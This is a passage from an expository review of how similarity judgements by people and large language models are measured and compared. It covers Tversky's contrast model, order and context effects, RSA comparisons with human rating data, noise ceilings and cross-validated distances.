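- Symmetry: δ(a, b) = δ(b, a).
- Triangle inequality: δ(a, b) + δ(b, c) ≥ δ(a, c). Going from a to c by way of b is never shorter than going straight there.

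Psychologists who turned similarity judgements into maps, for example by multidimensional scaling, assumed that these rules held. Amos Tversky argued in *Features of Similarity* (1977) that people's judgements give reason to doubt all three.

His evidence against minimality comes from recognition experiments. The chance that people call two identical stimuli "same" varies between stimuli, and people sometimes mistake an object for a different one more often than they identify it correctly. This matters little for RSA, which discards the diagonal of the matrix.

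Tversky argued that similarity judgements are not symmetric because a comparison has a subject and a referent. We say that an ellipse is like a circle, or that a son resembles his father, and seldom the reverse, because we tend to use the more prominent thing as the referent. Likewise, people judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea.

Tversky gave a counterexample to the triangle inequality, based on William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are geographically close, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. He was more cautious about this axiom because it compares sums of distances, so a ranking of similarities alone can't refute it.

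### The contrast model

Tversky proposed comparing features instead of measuring distances. If A and B are the sets of features that a person considers for a and b, the similarity of a to b is

s(a, b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A)

Here A∩B contains the features that a and b share, A−B those that only a has, and B−A those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and in the simplest case it counts them. The weights θ, α and β depend on the task. Tversky expected people to pay more attention to the subject of a comparison than to its referent, which would make α larger than β.

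Suppose North Korea and China share 4 features, 2 features are peculiar to North Korea and 6 are peculiar to China. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2:

- "North Korea is like China": 4 − 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 6 = 1.2
- "China is like North Korea": 4 − 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 2 = −1.2

A negative score has no special meaning because the scale has no natural zero. China's many distinctive features reduce the similarity much more when China is the subject than when it is the referent.

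The difference between the two scores is (α − β)[f(B−A) − f(A−B)], which here is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. It is zero if the two countries are equally prominent or if α = β. Tversky therefore expected symmetric answers to a question that treats both items alike, such as "How similar are a and b to each other?"

The model also explains why minimality fails. An item shares all its features with itself, so its similarity to itself is θf(A), which is 10 for China and 6 for North Korea.

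### The country study

In *Studies of Similarity*, Tversky and Gati tested the prediction on 21 pairs of countries in which one country was more prominent, such as the USA and Mexico. Of 69 students asked which phrase they preferred, 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" over the reverse. Two other groups of 77 students then rated how similar the first country in each pair was to the second, on a scale from 1 to 20. The groups differed only in the order of the countries within each pair.

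Ratings were 0.42 points higher on average when the less prominent country was the subject (p < 0.01). China's similarity to North Korea was rated 13.1, and North Korea's similarity to China about 14.2. Several pairs showed the opposite pattern, including Japan and the Philippines.

An average difference of 0.42 is small compared with the differences between pairs, whose ratings ranged from about 3.4 for the USSR and Israel to about 17 for the USA and Canada, so reversing a pair would rarely move it far in the ranking that Spearman's correlation uses.

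People also respond asymmetrically when they see only one item. Tversky notes that people shown "leopard" are more likely to think of "tiger" than people shown "tiger" are to think of "leopard". The count matrices from free association and forced choice can also be asymmetric, but computing cosine similarity hides this.

Researchers make another assumption when they subtract a similarity rating from 100 to get a dissimilarity, which is that similarity and difference are opposites. Tversky and Gati asked one group of students which of two pairs of countries was more similar, and another group which was more different. Most students in both groups chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal, 67% for similarity and 70% for difference. According to the contrast model, this happened because the students knew more features of the two Germanys, both shared and distinctive, and because people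 give shared features more weight when judging similarity than when judging difference. The subtraction usually does little harm, though. For 21 pairs of countries, ratings of similarity and of difference correlated at −0.98.

### How the other options change the answer

Tversky also argued that the similarity of two items depends on what else is on offer. He asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria, and varied one of the three:

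| Third option | Sweden | Hungary | Third option's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Replacing Poland with Norway changed the country judged more similar to Austria from Sweden to Hungary. Tversky explained this with what he called the diagnosticity principle, under which a feature counts for more when it helps to sort the items at hand into groups. Most people grouped Austria with Sweden, and Poland with Hungary, when the set included Poland, but nearly everyone grouped Austria with Hungary when it included Norway, and this made Austria and Hungary seem more alike.

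But Norway may simply have drawn choices away from Sweden. Suppose everyone who chose Norway would otherwise have chosen Sweden, and everyone who chose Poland would otherwise have chosen Hungary. Sweden would then have 49% in the first set and 40% in the second, a gap of 9 points instead of 35.

In *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle* (2014), Evers and Lakens examined this possibility in two pre-registered replications. The average effect was 4.75%, about half the 9% Tversky found across 20 sets of countries. Once they ruled out such vote-splitting, a meta-analysis of their data gave no indication of a remaining effect. The evidence that diagnosticity changes similarity itself is therefore weak.

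Vote-splitting is still a problem for matrices built from choices. In the forced-choice task of Schiekiera and colleagues, a model given the cue "dog" might pick "cat" from one group of candidates but not from another that also contains "wolf" and "puppy", so the cell for dog and cat depends on which group the shuffle put "cat" in. Repeating the task with new groups would average this out but would require many more queries.

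Each triplet offers only two options, so no third option can draw choices away from one of them. The two options may still suggest which features matter, but ordinal embedding assumes that the distance from cat to rat is the same in every triplet. Drawing the triplets at random at least stops any one context from dominating a cell of the matrix.

Context can affect ratings too. Tversky and Gati found that people rated neighbouring countries 0.57 points more similar, on a 20-point scale, when the list mixed European and American pairs than when all the pairs came from one continent. A language model that rates each pair in a fresh conversation has no such list in its context. If the experimenter puts fifty pairs in one prompt to save money, the other pairs become part of the context for each rating.

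### Repeating the country study on language models

Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, asked eight models to rate the similarity of the 21 country pairs from 0 to 20. The models were Mistral 7B, five versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They tested each model with three wordings ("assess the degree to which" A is similar to B, "is A similar to B?" and "how similar are A and B?") at each of four temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5, for a total of 96 settings.

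They counted a setting as human-like if it met two criteria. First, the ratings had to be significantly higher when the less prominent country came first, in a one-sided test at the 5% level. Second, the ratings had to not differ significantly when one prompt contained both orders, because they expected most people to give identical ratings when shown the two questions side by side.

The text of the paper reports that nine settings met both criteria, but its table lists only eight. Either number is unimpressive, because 96 tests at the 5% level would produce about five significant results on the first criterion alone even if no model had any order effect. The smallest p-value in the table is 0.017, and a standard Bonferroni correction for 96 tests would require about 0.0005. Uprety and colleagues describe GPT-4 as aligned with human judgements at a temperature of 0.5, but it met both criteria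 in only that one of its twelve settings.

The study doesn't establish that the models answer symmetrically, either. All of them rated some pairs differently in the two orders. The test averages signed differences, counting those in the direction Tversky predicted as positive, so differences in opposite directions cancel. But a three-point change in a cell is a problem for RSA in either direction.

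### Meaning or position

Three of the eight listed settings used the wording "how similar are A and B?", which has no subject or referent. The contrast model predicts symmetry for this wording, so these asymmetries, if real, may come from word order rather than the meaning of the comparison.

In a rating task, the two explanations are hard to separate because the subject of an English comparison normally comes first. A model that gives more weight to whichever country comes first will behave as if α were larger than β. An experimenter could separate the explanations by asking "Compared with China, how similar is North Korea?" The answer should resemble the one for "North Korea is similar to China" if the asymmetry depends on meaning, and the one for "China is similar to North Korea" if it depends on position.

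In a choice task, a model can have a cruder bias, preferring the first or last option regardless of its content. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) cites a study by Rupprecht and colleagues in which almost all of 18 models had a consistent bias toward later options in survey questions.

One remedy is to estimate the preference and remove it. *DIAL* (2026) describes a method for language models that judge pairs of responses, in which each judge has its own term for the effect of order. Applied to a triplet with anchor a, where option b comes before option c, the same idea gives

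log [ P(b) / P(c) ] = s(a, b) − s(a, c) + γ

where γ is the preference for the first position. When c comes first, the sign of γ changes. Suppose the anchor is "cat", and a model chooses "dog" over "rat" 90% of the time when "dog" comes first and 70% of the time when it comes second. The log-odds are 2.20 and 0.85. Half their sum, 1.52, is the advantage of "dog" in similarity, and half their difference, 0.67, is γ.

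The simplest way to find γ, the preference for the first position, is to ask about each pair in both orders, but γ can also be found when every pair appears in only one order. With options b, c and d for the same anchor, the experimenter can show b before c, c before d, and d before b. Adding the three log-odds of choosing the first option cancels the similarities and leaves 3γ. γ cannot be found if each option always appears in the same position, because a preference for the first position is then indistinguishable from greater similarity.

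This correction assumes that a model has a fixed preference for one position, which is doubtful. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a set of replications of political science studies, a model chose between pairs of statements in both orders. Reversing the order changed the winner in 8.8% of cases in one study, where the model leaned toward the second statement, and in 8.5% of cases in another, where it had almost no overall lean. Random variation can explain only a small part of these changes, since repeating identical questions gave the same winner 98.6% of the time.

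*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) provides stronger evidence that the effect varies with content. The experimenters varied whether a man or a woman came first in scenarios about different professions. The order made no significant difference to people's answers but a large difference to those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The size of that difference depended heavily on the profession, so no single value of γ can correct for it.

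Order effects would probably distort a matrix very little in *JEV versus LLMs*, where the scores derived from the two orders correlate at 0.982. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), order effects were small for most of the models tested but reached 23.3 percentage points for gpt-5-mini on yes/no questions.

A low rate of changed answers can also hide a position preference. Kang asked the small open model Qwen3-4B pairs of yes/no questions in both orders and measured the probability of each answer. For 17 of 18 pairs, the model was almost certain of its answers. When a model is that certain, a moderate position preference leaves most choices unchanged but reverses the few close ones. Close choices, such as whether a tortoise is more like a turtle or a terrapin, determine the structure within a category. Kang found that the answer labels also mattered, so an experimenter who labels the options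 "A" and "B" should swap the labels too.

Position can have an effect even when the experimenter never compares two options. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026), models scored the similarity of two documents, and the score depended on where in the text they differed. Swapping the documents would not remove that effect, which could matter when the items are long. Position can also bias scores when one prompt asks for several ratings of the same item. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), a criterion's position in the list significantly affected its score in 58 of 60 tests. Bollepally and colleagues rated each sentence on 40 questions, and a study that puts all 40 in one prompt to save queries should vary their order.

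### Asking in one order or averaging two

If a study asks about each pair in only one order, the matrix depends on how the experimenter arranged the list. In the worked example, the pair of North Korea and China scores 1.2 or −1.2 depending on the order, so it could rank above or below a pair that scores 0.5 in both orders. With an alphabetical list, China would be the subject in its comparisons with Japan, North Korea and Vietnam, and would seem less similar to all of them. If the experimenter gave people and models the same list, both matrices could contain this distortion, which would raise their correlation. Choosing the order at random for each pair turns the distortion into noise.

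Averaging the two orders solves this problem but discards the asymmetry itself. In the contrast model, the average is

θf(A∩B) − ½(α + β)[ f(A−B) + f(B−A) ]

which for North Korea and China is 4 − 0.5 × 8 = 0. Two equally prominent countries with 4 shared features and 4 peculiar features each would also score 0. The averaged matrix therefore can't distinguish a famous country and an obscure one from two equals. Nor does it reveal whether people and a model disagree about the direction of the asymmetry.

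Once the model has rated each pair in both orders, keeping both halves of the similarity matrix requires no further queries. Ogg and colleagues presented every pair in both orders and paired every word with itself, so their data can be used to check symmetry and minimality directly. Some questions also need to be repeated in the same order, because the model's answers to an identical question may differ too.

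### Whether RSA needs true distances

Tversky and Gati did not want to abandon maps. They call the violations reliable but "relatively small", and compare a map of similarities to a surveyor's use of plane geometry, which ignores the earth's curvature because the error is negligible over short distances. Ku and colleagues give an example of a useful map for a language model. When GPT-3 judged the similarity of musical tones, it rated tones an octave apart as more alike than their distance in pitch would suggest, and a helix fitted the judgements best, as it does for people.

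A spatial model can also absorb some asymmetry. If the prominence of features simply adds up, the contrast model's deviation from the average of the two orders is

½(α − β)[ f(B) − f(A) ]

For North Korea with 6 features and China with 10, this is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, which is the deviation in the example. The deviation depends only on how prominent each item is on its own, so a symmetric matrix plus one number per item can reproduce every asymmetry that this version of the model allows.

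Some asymmetries in human similarity judgements cannot be captured by giving each item one number. In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017), people rated how similar the relation between two words was to the relation between two others, and about 50 people rated each comparison in each order. Order tended to affect the ratings when one word pair had several relations and shared only a less obvious one with the other pair. This asymmetry depends on which two pairs are compared.

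Violations of the triangle inequality are easier to deal with. Suppose the distances are 2 from Jamaica to Cuba, 3 from Cuba to Russia and 10 from Jamaica to Russia. Adding 5 to each gives 7, 8 and 15, which satisfy the axiom. Adding the same constant to every cell changes neither Pearson's nor Spearman's correlation, so the RSA score stays exactly the same. (A map drawn from the new numbers would look different.)

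RSA therefore depends more on comparable matrices than on true distances. If people and a model both judge North Korea to be closer to China than China is to North Korea, their matrices can still correlate well, as long as both rated the pairs in the same order. The comparison is less reliable if people rated pairs in one order while the model's ratings are averaged over both, or if the model chose from sixteen words and people chose from two. Suresh and colleagues avoided the second problem by giving people and models the same triplets. Even with the same questions, a model may favour options in certain positions when people do not, so the order of the options still has to vary.

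## Comparing a model's similarity matrix with a human one

The eight people in the study by Ogg and colleagues each rated all 2,211 pairs of the 67 nouns over three sessions, moving a slider to show how related the two objects were. Each person saw each pair in only one order.

The models did the task as 24 simulated participants, whose names combined eight surnames with "Ms.", "Mr." and "Dr." Ogg and colleagues averaged the 24 matrices from each model into one, averaged the eight human matrices into another, and computed Spearman's rank correlation between the two averages. They also did this separately for pairs within a category (cow and goat) and pairs from different categories (cow and phone):

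| System | All pairs | Within a category | Between categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.740 | 0.781 | 0.598 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.736 | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4 | 0.696 | 0.780 | 0.510 |
| Gemma2-9b | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.474 |
| GloVe word vectors | 0.643 | 0.801 | 0.485 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.456 | 0.472 | 0.293 |

The language models in this table date from 2024 or earlier, so their ranking is out of date. The GloVe result still matters because it shows how much of the human matrix a far simpler system can reproduce.

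### What a strong word-vector baseline implies

GloVe, published in 2014, gives each word a fixed list of 300 numbers, which its developers computed from how often words occur near each other in web text. It can't take a question as input or produce a rating, so Ogg and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between the lists for each pair of words.

GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the human average at 0.643, well above GPT-3.5's. Within categories, GloVe matched human ratings better than every language model in the study. A system can therefore predict that people will find a cow more like a goat than like some other animal just from which words appear near those animals' names in text. A high within-category correlation is thus no evidence that a model knows anything more about cows. GPT-4o's advantage comes mainly from pairs that cross categories, where it scored 0.598 and GloVe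 scored 0.485. Even there, GPT-4o rated many pairs near zero and so missed distinctions that people made.

GPT-3.5's training text presumably contained much the same co-occurrences as GloVe's, so it may have had the information but scored low because it was bad at turning it into ratings. Unlike GloVe, GPT-3.5 had to do a rating task, and a behavioural matrix reflects both what a model has learned and how well it does the task.

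The wording of the task may have favoured GloVe. The raters judged how *related* two things were, and related things, such as a cook and soup, tend to appear in the same sentences. Word vectors do worse on SimLex-999, a set of human similarity ratings that *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) describes as challenging for traditional word embeddings. But the wording can't fully explain GloVe's result. Ogg and colleagues also had a second human matrix for 55 of the objects, based on people's choices of the odd one out among three photographs. GloVe and GPT-4o's word ratings correlated with it almost equally, at 0.678 and 0.686.

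### The average rater and the individual

The eight people agreed with each other only moderately, with correlations between pairs ranging from 0.363 to 0.654 (median 0.504). GPT-4o's 0.740 is higher than all of these, but it is a correlation with an average rather than with an individual, so it doesn't show that the model is more humanlike than the people.

Suppose each person's matrix consists of a pattern that everyone shares plus personal deviations that are unrelated from one person to the next. Averaging cancels much of the deviation. If any two people correlate at r, a new person's expected correlation with the average of n others is

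r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.504 and n = 8 this is 0.67, which is about what a ninth rater would have scored on the test where GPT-4o scored 0.740 and GloVe 0.643. The estimate is rough because some pairs of real raters agree more than others. The comparison also slightly favours the GPT and Gemma models, because each of their matrices is an average of 24 runs. Still, it suggests that GPT-4o predicted the group's average judgement at least as well as another person would have, and that GloVe came close.

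A psychologist who needs rough similarity ratings for several hundred everyday nouns could get them from a model in an afternoon. Ogg and colleagues suggest using models this way to develop and check experimental materials.

Matching an individual is harder. The highest correlation between one simulated participant and one person was 0.633, for a run of GPT-4o-mini. This is within the range of correlations between two people, so a model can resemble a given person about as well as another person does. But even a model that reproduced the shared pattern perfectly would correlate with a typical individual at only √0.504 (0.71), because it would lack that person's deviations from the pattern. Giving a model 24 names did not produce such deviations, since the runs of the best models were much more alike than the eight people were.

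The average human rating can also differ from every individual rating. If half the raters think of a whale as a kind of big fish and rate its similarity to a shark at 90, while the other half think of it as a mammal and rate the similarity at 10, a model that answers 50 matches the average exactly but is 40 points away from every rater.

### Triplet choices about objects

Ogg and colleagues had only eight raters because rating thousands of pairs takes so long. The odd-one-out task spreads the work over many people. 12,340 people made 4.7 million choices among the 1,854 kinds of object photographed in the THINGS database.

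Du and colleagues (2025) gave language models a similar task in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. According to Ogg and colleagues, Du's team found high agreement with human judgements and brain responses, although their RSA mostly compared the models' embeddings with brain responses rather than two sets of ratings with each other.

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) compared the THINGS choices with answers from 77 open-weight models. They asked each model 35,000 questions about 128 of the objects, in the form "which item is most similar to item x: item y or item z?" They used the answers to fit a 30-dimensional map of the objects for each model, with the crowd-kernel method that Suresh's group had used for tools and reptiles.

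To compare two maps, they used a Procrustes transformation, which shifts, rotates and resizes the model's map until it lies as close as possible to the human one. The score is

R² = 1 − (squared distances left between the maps) / (total squared spread of the human map)

An R² of 1 means that the maps coincide. The score can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's 0.740 because it is not a correlation between similarity matrices, but Studdiford and colleagues report that it gave much the same ranking of the models as RSA.

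The best predictor of a model's R² was instruction tuning, the additional training that teaches a model to follow requests. Larger models also matched people better (r = 0.45 between size and R²), but size made no significant difference once the analysis controlled for the models' other characteristics. Instruction tuning also makes a model better at answering the question, so some of the improvement in R² may come from this rather than from more human concepts. R² correlated at 0.68 with scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

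The people and the models also did slightly different tasks. People saw three photographs and rejected one, while the models read three words and matched one to another. Studdiford and colleagues argue that the two formats lead to comparable structures. But a photograph of a taxi shows its colour and shape, and the word doesn't, so some disagreement between people and models may come from the materials. People also disagree with each other. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* estimates that they make the same odd-one-out choice 67.67% of the time, where guessing would give 33%.

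### Colours, sounds and tastes

A model trained mainly on text has read about the colour red but may never have seen it. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, tested how much of people's perceptual similarity structure such a model could recover. They described each stimulus in writing, for example by giving a colour as the hexadecimal code that web designers use, and asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate pairs from 0 to 1. They collected ten ratings per pair from each model and correlated the averages with human data:

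| Domain | Stimuli | Pearson correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 16 recordings | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The stimuli in the top three domains can all be written as numbers. The code #FF0000 specifies how much red, green and blue light to mix, so a program can calculate that it is close to #FF1010 without any information about what red looks like. The eight tones in the loudness set differ only in decibels, so subtracting one level from another would give a fairly good estimate of how similar two tones are. Timbre has the lowest score, and its stimuli, such as a cello and an oboe, can't be compared by subtraction.

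Subtraction on a single scale doesn't explain everything, though. In this study's judgements of musical tones, which Ku and colleagues also describe, similarity rises at the octave. Subtraction would make tones an octave apart less alike than tones eleven semitones apart. A model could have learned about octaves from writing about music, and Marjieh and colleagues wanted to find out how much of perception language alone can convey.

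The correlations also benefited from human ratings in the prompts. Every prompt included three pairs with their actual human ratings, to show the model what kind of number to give. Marjieh and colleagues call this a very small fraction of the data, which is true for pitch, with 300 pairs of different tones. But the eight loudness levels make only 28 pairs, so three examples were about a tenth of the loudness data.

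For two domains, Marjieh and colleagues could measure how well people agreed with each other by splitting the raters into halves. The halves correlated at 0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants, while GPT-4 reached 0.92 and 0.57 against the human ratings. The researchers conclude that GPT-4 performs on a par with humans. However, GPT-4 was compared with the mean of all the raters, while each half was compared with the noisier mean of the other half, so a high correlation was harder for the halves to reach. The researchers also note that their analysis is restricted to population averages, and leave open whether the models capture differences between individuals.

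### Sensory and motor features of words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked about the senses in another way. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,442 words on 18 features, one feature at a time, and compared the answers with two large published sets of human ratings. The features fall into three domains:

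- Seven are non-sensorimotor, such as how pleasant, how exciting or how concrete a thing is.
- Six are sensory, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it.
- Five are motor, such as how much people experience it through actions of the hand or the torso.

Xu and colleagues first compared individual people with individual runs of a model, one feature at a time, using the agreement between two people as a benchmark. GPT-4 fell detectably short of this benchmark on two of the six sensory features and three of the five motor features, but on none of the seven non-sensorimotor features. The other three models fell short on every sensory and motor feature.

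They then used RSA to consider the features of a domain together. In the sensory domain, for example, the Euclidean distance between two words depends on all six ratings. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but pasta can still be closer to noodles because the two look and taste alike. For both Google's and OpenAI's models, the average correlation between a model's matrix and a person's was about 0.2 lower in the motor domain than in the non-sensorimotor one. In the sensory domain, it was more than 0.2 lower than in the non-sensorimotor domain for Google's models, but only about 0.02 lower for OpenAI's.

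The contrast in the paper's title holds well for motor features, but for sensory features it depends on the model. The RSA comparison across domains has no human benchmark, and people may also agree less with each other on questions such as how much the torso has to do with a flower. However, the first analysis had a human benchmark and showed the same decline.

The wording of the prompt limits what we can conclude from these results. For the excitement ratings, Xu and colleagues asked the models to indicate "how arousing human beings think each word is", whereas people filling in the original questionnaire reported how the word made them feel. A good answer from a model therefore shows that it can predict what people tend to say.

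The evidence on whether training on images brings models closer to people is mixed. GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM were not. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the features most closely tied to vision. Across the 18 features, the strength of that tie accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 26% from PaLM to Gemini. However, these pairs of models differ in much more than images. In Marjieh and colleagues' study, GPT-4's lead over the average of the older models was 0.15 for colours, but also 0.16 for pitch and taste, which pictures should not help with. Studdiford and colleagues found no benefit from image training across their models, and a small disadvantage after allowing for other differences, though few of their models were trained on images. If images help at all, they probably help with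 specifically visual features, which a general question about similarity would hardly reveal.

Researchers can also use feature ratings to compare the features themselves instead of the words. Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, had 20 people and five models, up to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, rate 766 Mandarin words on ten features. They then computed the distances between features, so two features are close if the same words get similar ratings on both. Space was the feature furthest from the others in the human matrix, while animacy (how alive a thing seems) was furthest in the models' matrices. The four later models were closer to people than GPT-3.5 was. But a 10 × 10 matrix of features doesn't show which words a model treats as alike, so a high correlation here is not comparable with one from Ogg and colleagues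 or from Xu and colleagues.

### Agreement in ratings and agreement in relations

A model can match human ratings and still relate the items to each other differently than people do. Bollepally and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement in a study of figurative language, in which 211 students and several models rated 240 sentences on 40 questions.

To measure agreement in ratings, they averaged the answers to each question over all the sentences in a category, such as idioms. This gives 40 numbers for people and 40 for the model, which they correlated. To measure agreement in relations, they correlated the two matrices of distances between sentences. They did this with a basic prompt and with one that added rules about the format of the answer:

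| Model | Ratings, basic prompt | Relations, basic prompt | Ratings, added rules | Relations, added rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

In most cases the ratings agree better than the relations. A small example shows how this can happen. Four sentences, A to D, belong to the same category, and people and a model rate how funny each one is:

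| | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Model | 9 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 6 |

The model and people give the category the same average funniness rating, but they differ on which sentences are funny. People find A and B equally funny, while the model rates them 6 points apart. Over the six pairs of sentences, the human distances are 0, 6, 6, 6, 6 and 0 and the model's are 6, 0, 6, 6, 0 and 6, which correlate at −0.5.

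The reverse can happen too, as it did for Llama-3.2 with the basic prompt. Suppose a model adds a fixed amount cₖ to every answer to question k, perhaps because it tends to say yes when asked if something is positive and no when asked if it is loud. Its distances don't change, because the constant cancels in every difference:

(xᵢₖ + cₖ) − (xⱼₖ + cₖ) = xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ

But its 40 averages shift by 40 different amounts, which can ruin their correlation with people's averages. The model then relates the sentences exactly as people do but gives quite different ratings.

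The effect of adding a constant to a model's ratings depends on what the researcher correlates. Xu and colleagues correlated ratings across words for one feature at a time, and adding the same amount to every word's rating does not change that correlation. Such shifts do occur. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave higher ratings than people for hearing, touch and internal bodily sensation, although its overall pattern was mostly in line with theirs. Euclidean distances are sensitive to the spread of each feature's ratings. If a model uses the whole scale for taste but only the middle of it for smell, taste will dominate its similarity matrix, even if the model ranks the words correctly on both.

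Bollepally and colleagues infer from the lower relational scores that similar outputs can come from different underlying representations. That goes too far, because both scores come from the same outputs. Random error could also explain much of the gap. Each average in the rating measure combines many sentences, so random errors largely cancel, but a distance depends on the ratings of just two sentences. Averaging over about 28 students per sentence reduces the error in the human ratings, but a single answer from a model isn't averaged. Bollepally and colleagues also found that people's sentences lay closer together than any model's, which they interpret as tighter semantic clustering. Averaging could explain this too, because it pulls ratings towards the middle of the scale and so shrinks the distances.

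Agreement between two random groups of the students should show how high a relational score could go, but the paper reports it as 0.95 to 1.00 in one place and 0.75 to 0.85 in another. GPT-4's score of 0.64 is far below the first range but not very far below the second.

Bollepally and colleagues also tested a much newer model than the others, Google's Gemma-4-31B, alongside two predecessors. Its relational score was 0.71 on sarcastic sentences, against 0.59 for Gemma-3-27B, and 0.69 on Gen Z slang, against 0.43. But scores on emotional sentences fell across the series from 0.70 to 0.31, and scores on idioms and jokes remained low. Each score comes from 20 sentences, or 190 pairs, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The results don't show newer and larger models steadily getting closer to the human matrix.

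## Measurement error, repeated runs and significance tests

Gemma-4-31B's relational score on sarcastic sentences was 0.71, and Gemma-3-27B's was 0.59. To interpret that gap, we need to know how much each score would change if Bollepally and colleagues repeated the study with other students, other sentences or a second set of model answers. Neuroscientists developed most of the tools for estimating this variation, because their recordings are noisy and their subjects differ from one another.

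### Noise ceilings

No single matrix can perfectly match several people who disagree with each other. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the highest average correlation that any model could have with the individual people. The software released with *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) reports the ceiling as a range. A model that scores within this range performs as well as any model can, given the noise in the data.

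*Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* gives the usual recipe. For the upper bound, correlate each person's matrix with the average of everyone's, and average the results. For the lower bound, leave each person out of the average that they are compared with. Here are three made-up raters who scored the dissimilarity of six pairs from 1 to 6, with Pearson correlations in the last two rows:

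| Pair | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| hammer–saw | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| dog–hammer | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| dog–saw | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| cat–hammer | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| cat–saw | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| **Correlation with the average of all three** | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| **Correlation with the average of the other two** | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The upper bound is 0.86, and no matrix could score higher against these three people. This bound is too high because the average includes each rater's own quirks. The lower bound, 0.70, is too low because an average of two people is still a noisy estimate of what people have in common.

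If n raters all correlate with each other at r, the bounds are

lower = r√(n − 1) / √(1 + (n − 2)r)

upper = √( (1 + (n − 1)r) / n )

For the eight people in the study by Ogg and colleagues, whose median correlation was 0.504, this gives a range of roughly 0.66 to 0.75. GPT-4o's 0.740 can't be compared directly with this range because it is a correlation with the average of the eight, which is easier to match than the individuals. On the same assumptions, it corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56 with the individuals. GPT-4o therefore agrees with a typical person slightly better than another person does, but 0.56 is below the range, so it still misses part of what the eight people share.

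### Cross-validated distances

Noise inflates the distance between two patterns, and the remedy used for brain data, multiplying two independent estimates of the same difference, also works when a model describes items one at a time. If a model answers the 40 questions of Bollepally and colleagues about every sentence in two separate runs, the cross-validated squared distance is

d(i, j) = Σₖ ( xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ )ᵣᵤₙ ₁ × ( xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ )ᵣᵤₙ ₂

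Suppose two idioms both have a true rating of 5 on each of two questions. In run 1 the model gives the first idiom 6 and 5 and the second 5 and 6, so the differences are 1 and −1. In run 2 it gives the first idiom 6 and 6 and the second 5 and 5, so the differences are 1 and 1. The ordinary squared distance is 2 in each run, although the idioms' true ratings are identical. The cross-validated distance, which multiplies each difference in run 1 by the matching difference in run 2 and adds the products, is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0. Other pairs of runs might give 2 or −2, and over many repetitions the average is 0. Van den Bosch and colleagues advise keeping the negative values, because replacing them with zeros would bring the bias back.

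Random errors in the ratings can greatly inflate the distances between sentences. If each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the errors across 40 questions add an average of 2 × 40 × 1² = 80 to every squared distance, and two sentences with the same true ratings appear almost 9 units apart. This does not harm a rank correlation if the errors are equally large for all sentences, since every squared distance grows by about the same amount. But if a model answers more erratically about slang than about plain statements, the slang will appear too far from everything else.

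Cross-validation needs errors that differ between runs. At temperature 0, a second run usually repeats the first run's errors, so they don't cancel. Pairwise ratings mostly avoid the bias because the model gives the distance directly, and its errors can go either way. At the ends of the scale, though, errors can go only one way. If a pair's similarity should be 0, any error makes the rating too high.

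### What a model's runs are a sample of

In a brain study, each matrix usually comes from a separate person. Ogg and colleagues had 24 matrices per model, but one network produced all of them under 24 names. They measured agreement among these runs with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates the share of variation in the ratings due to real differences between the word pairs rather than differences between raters or random error. It equals 1 when all raters give identical answers.

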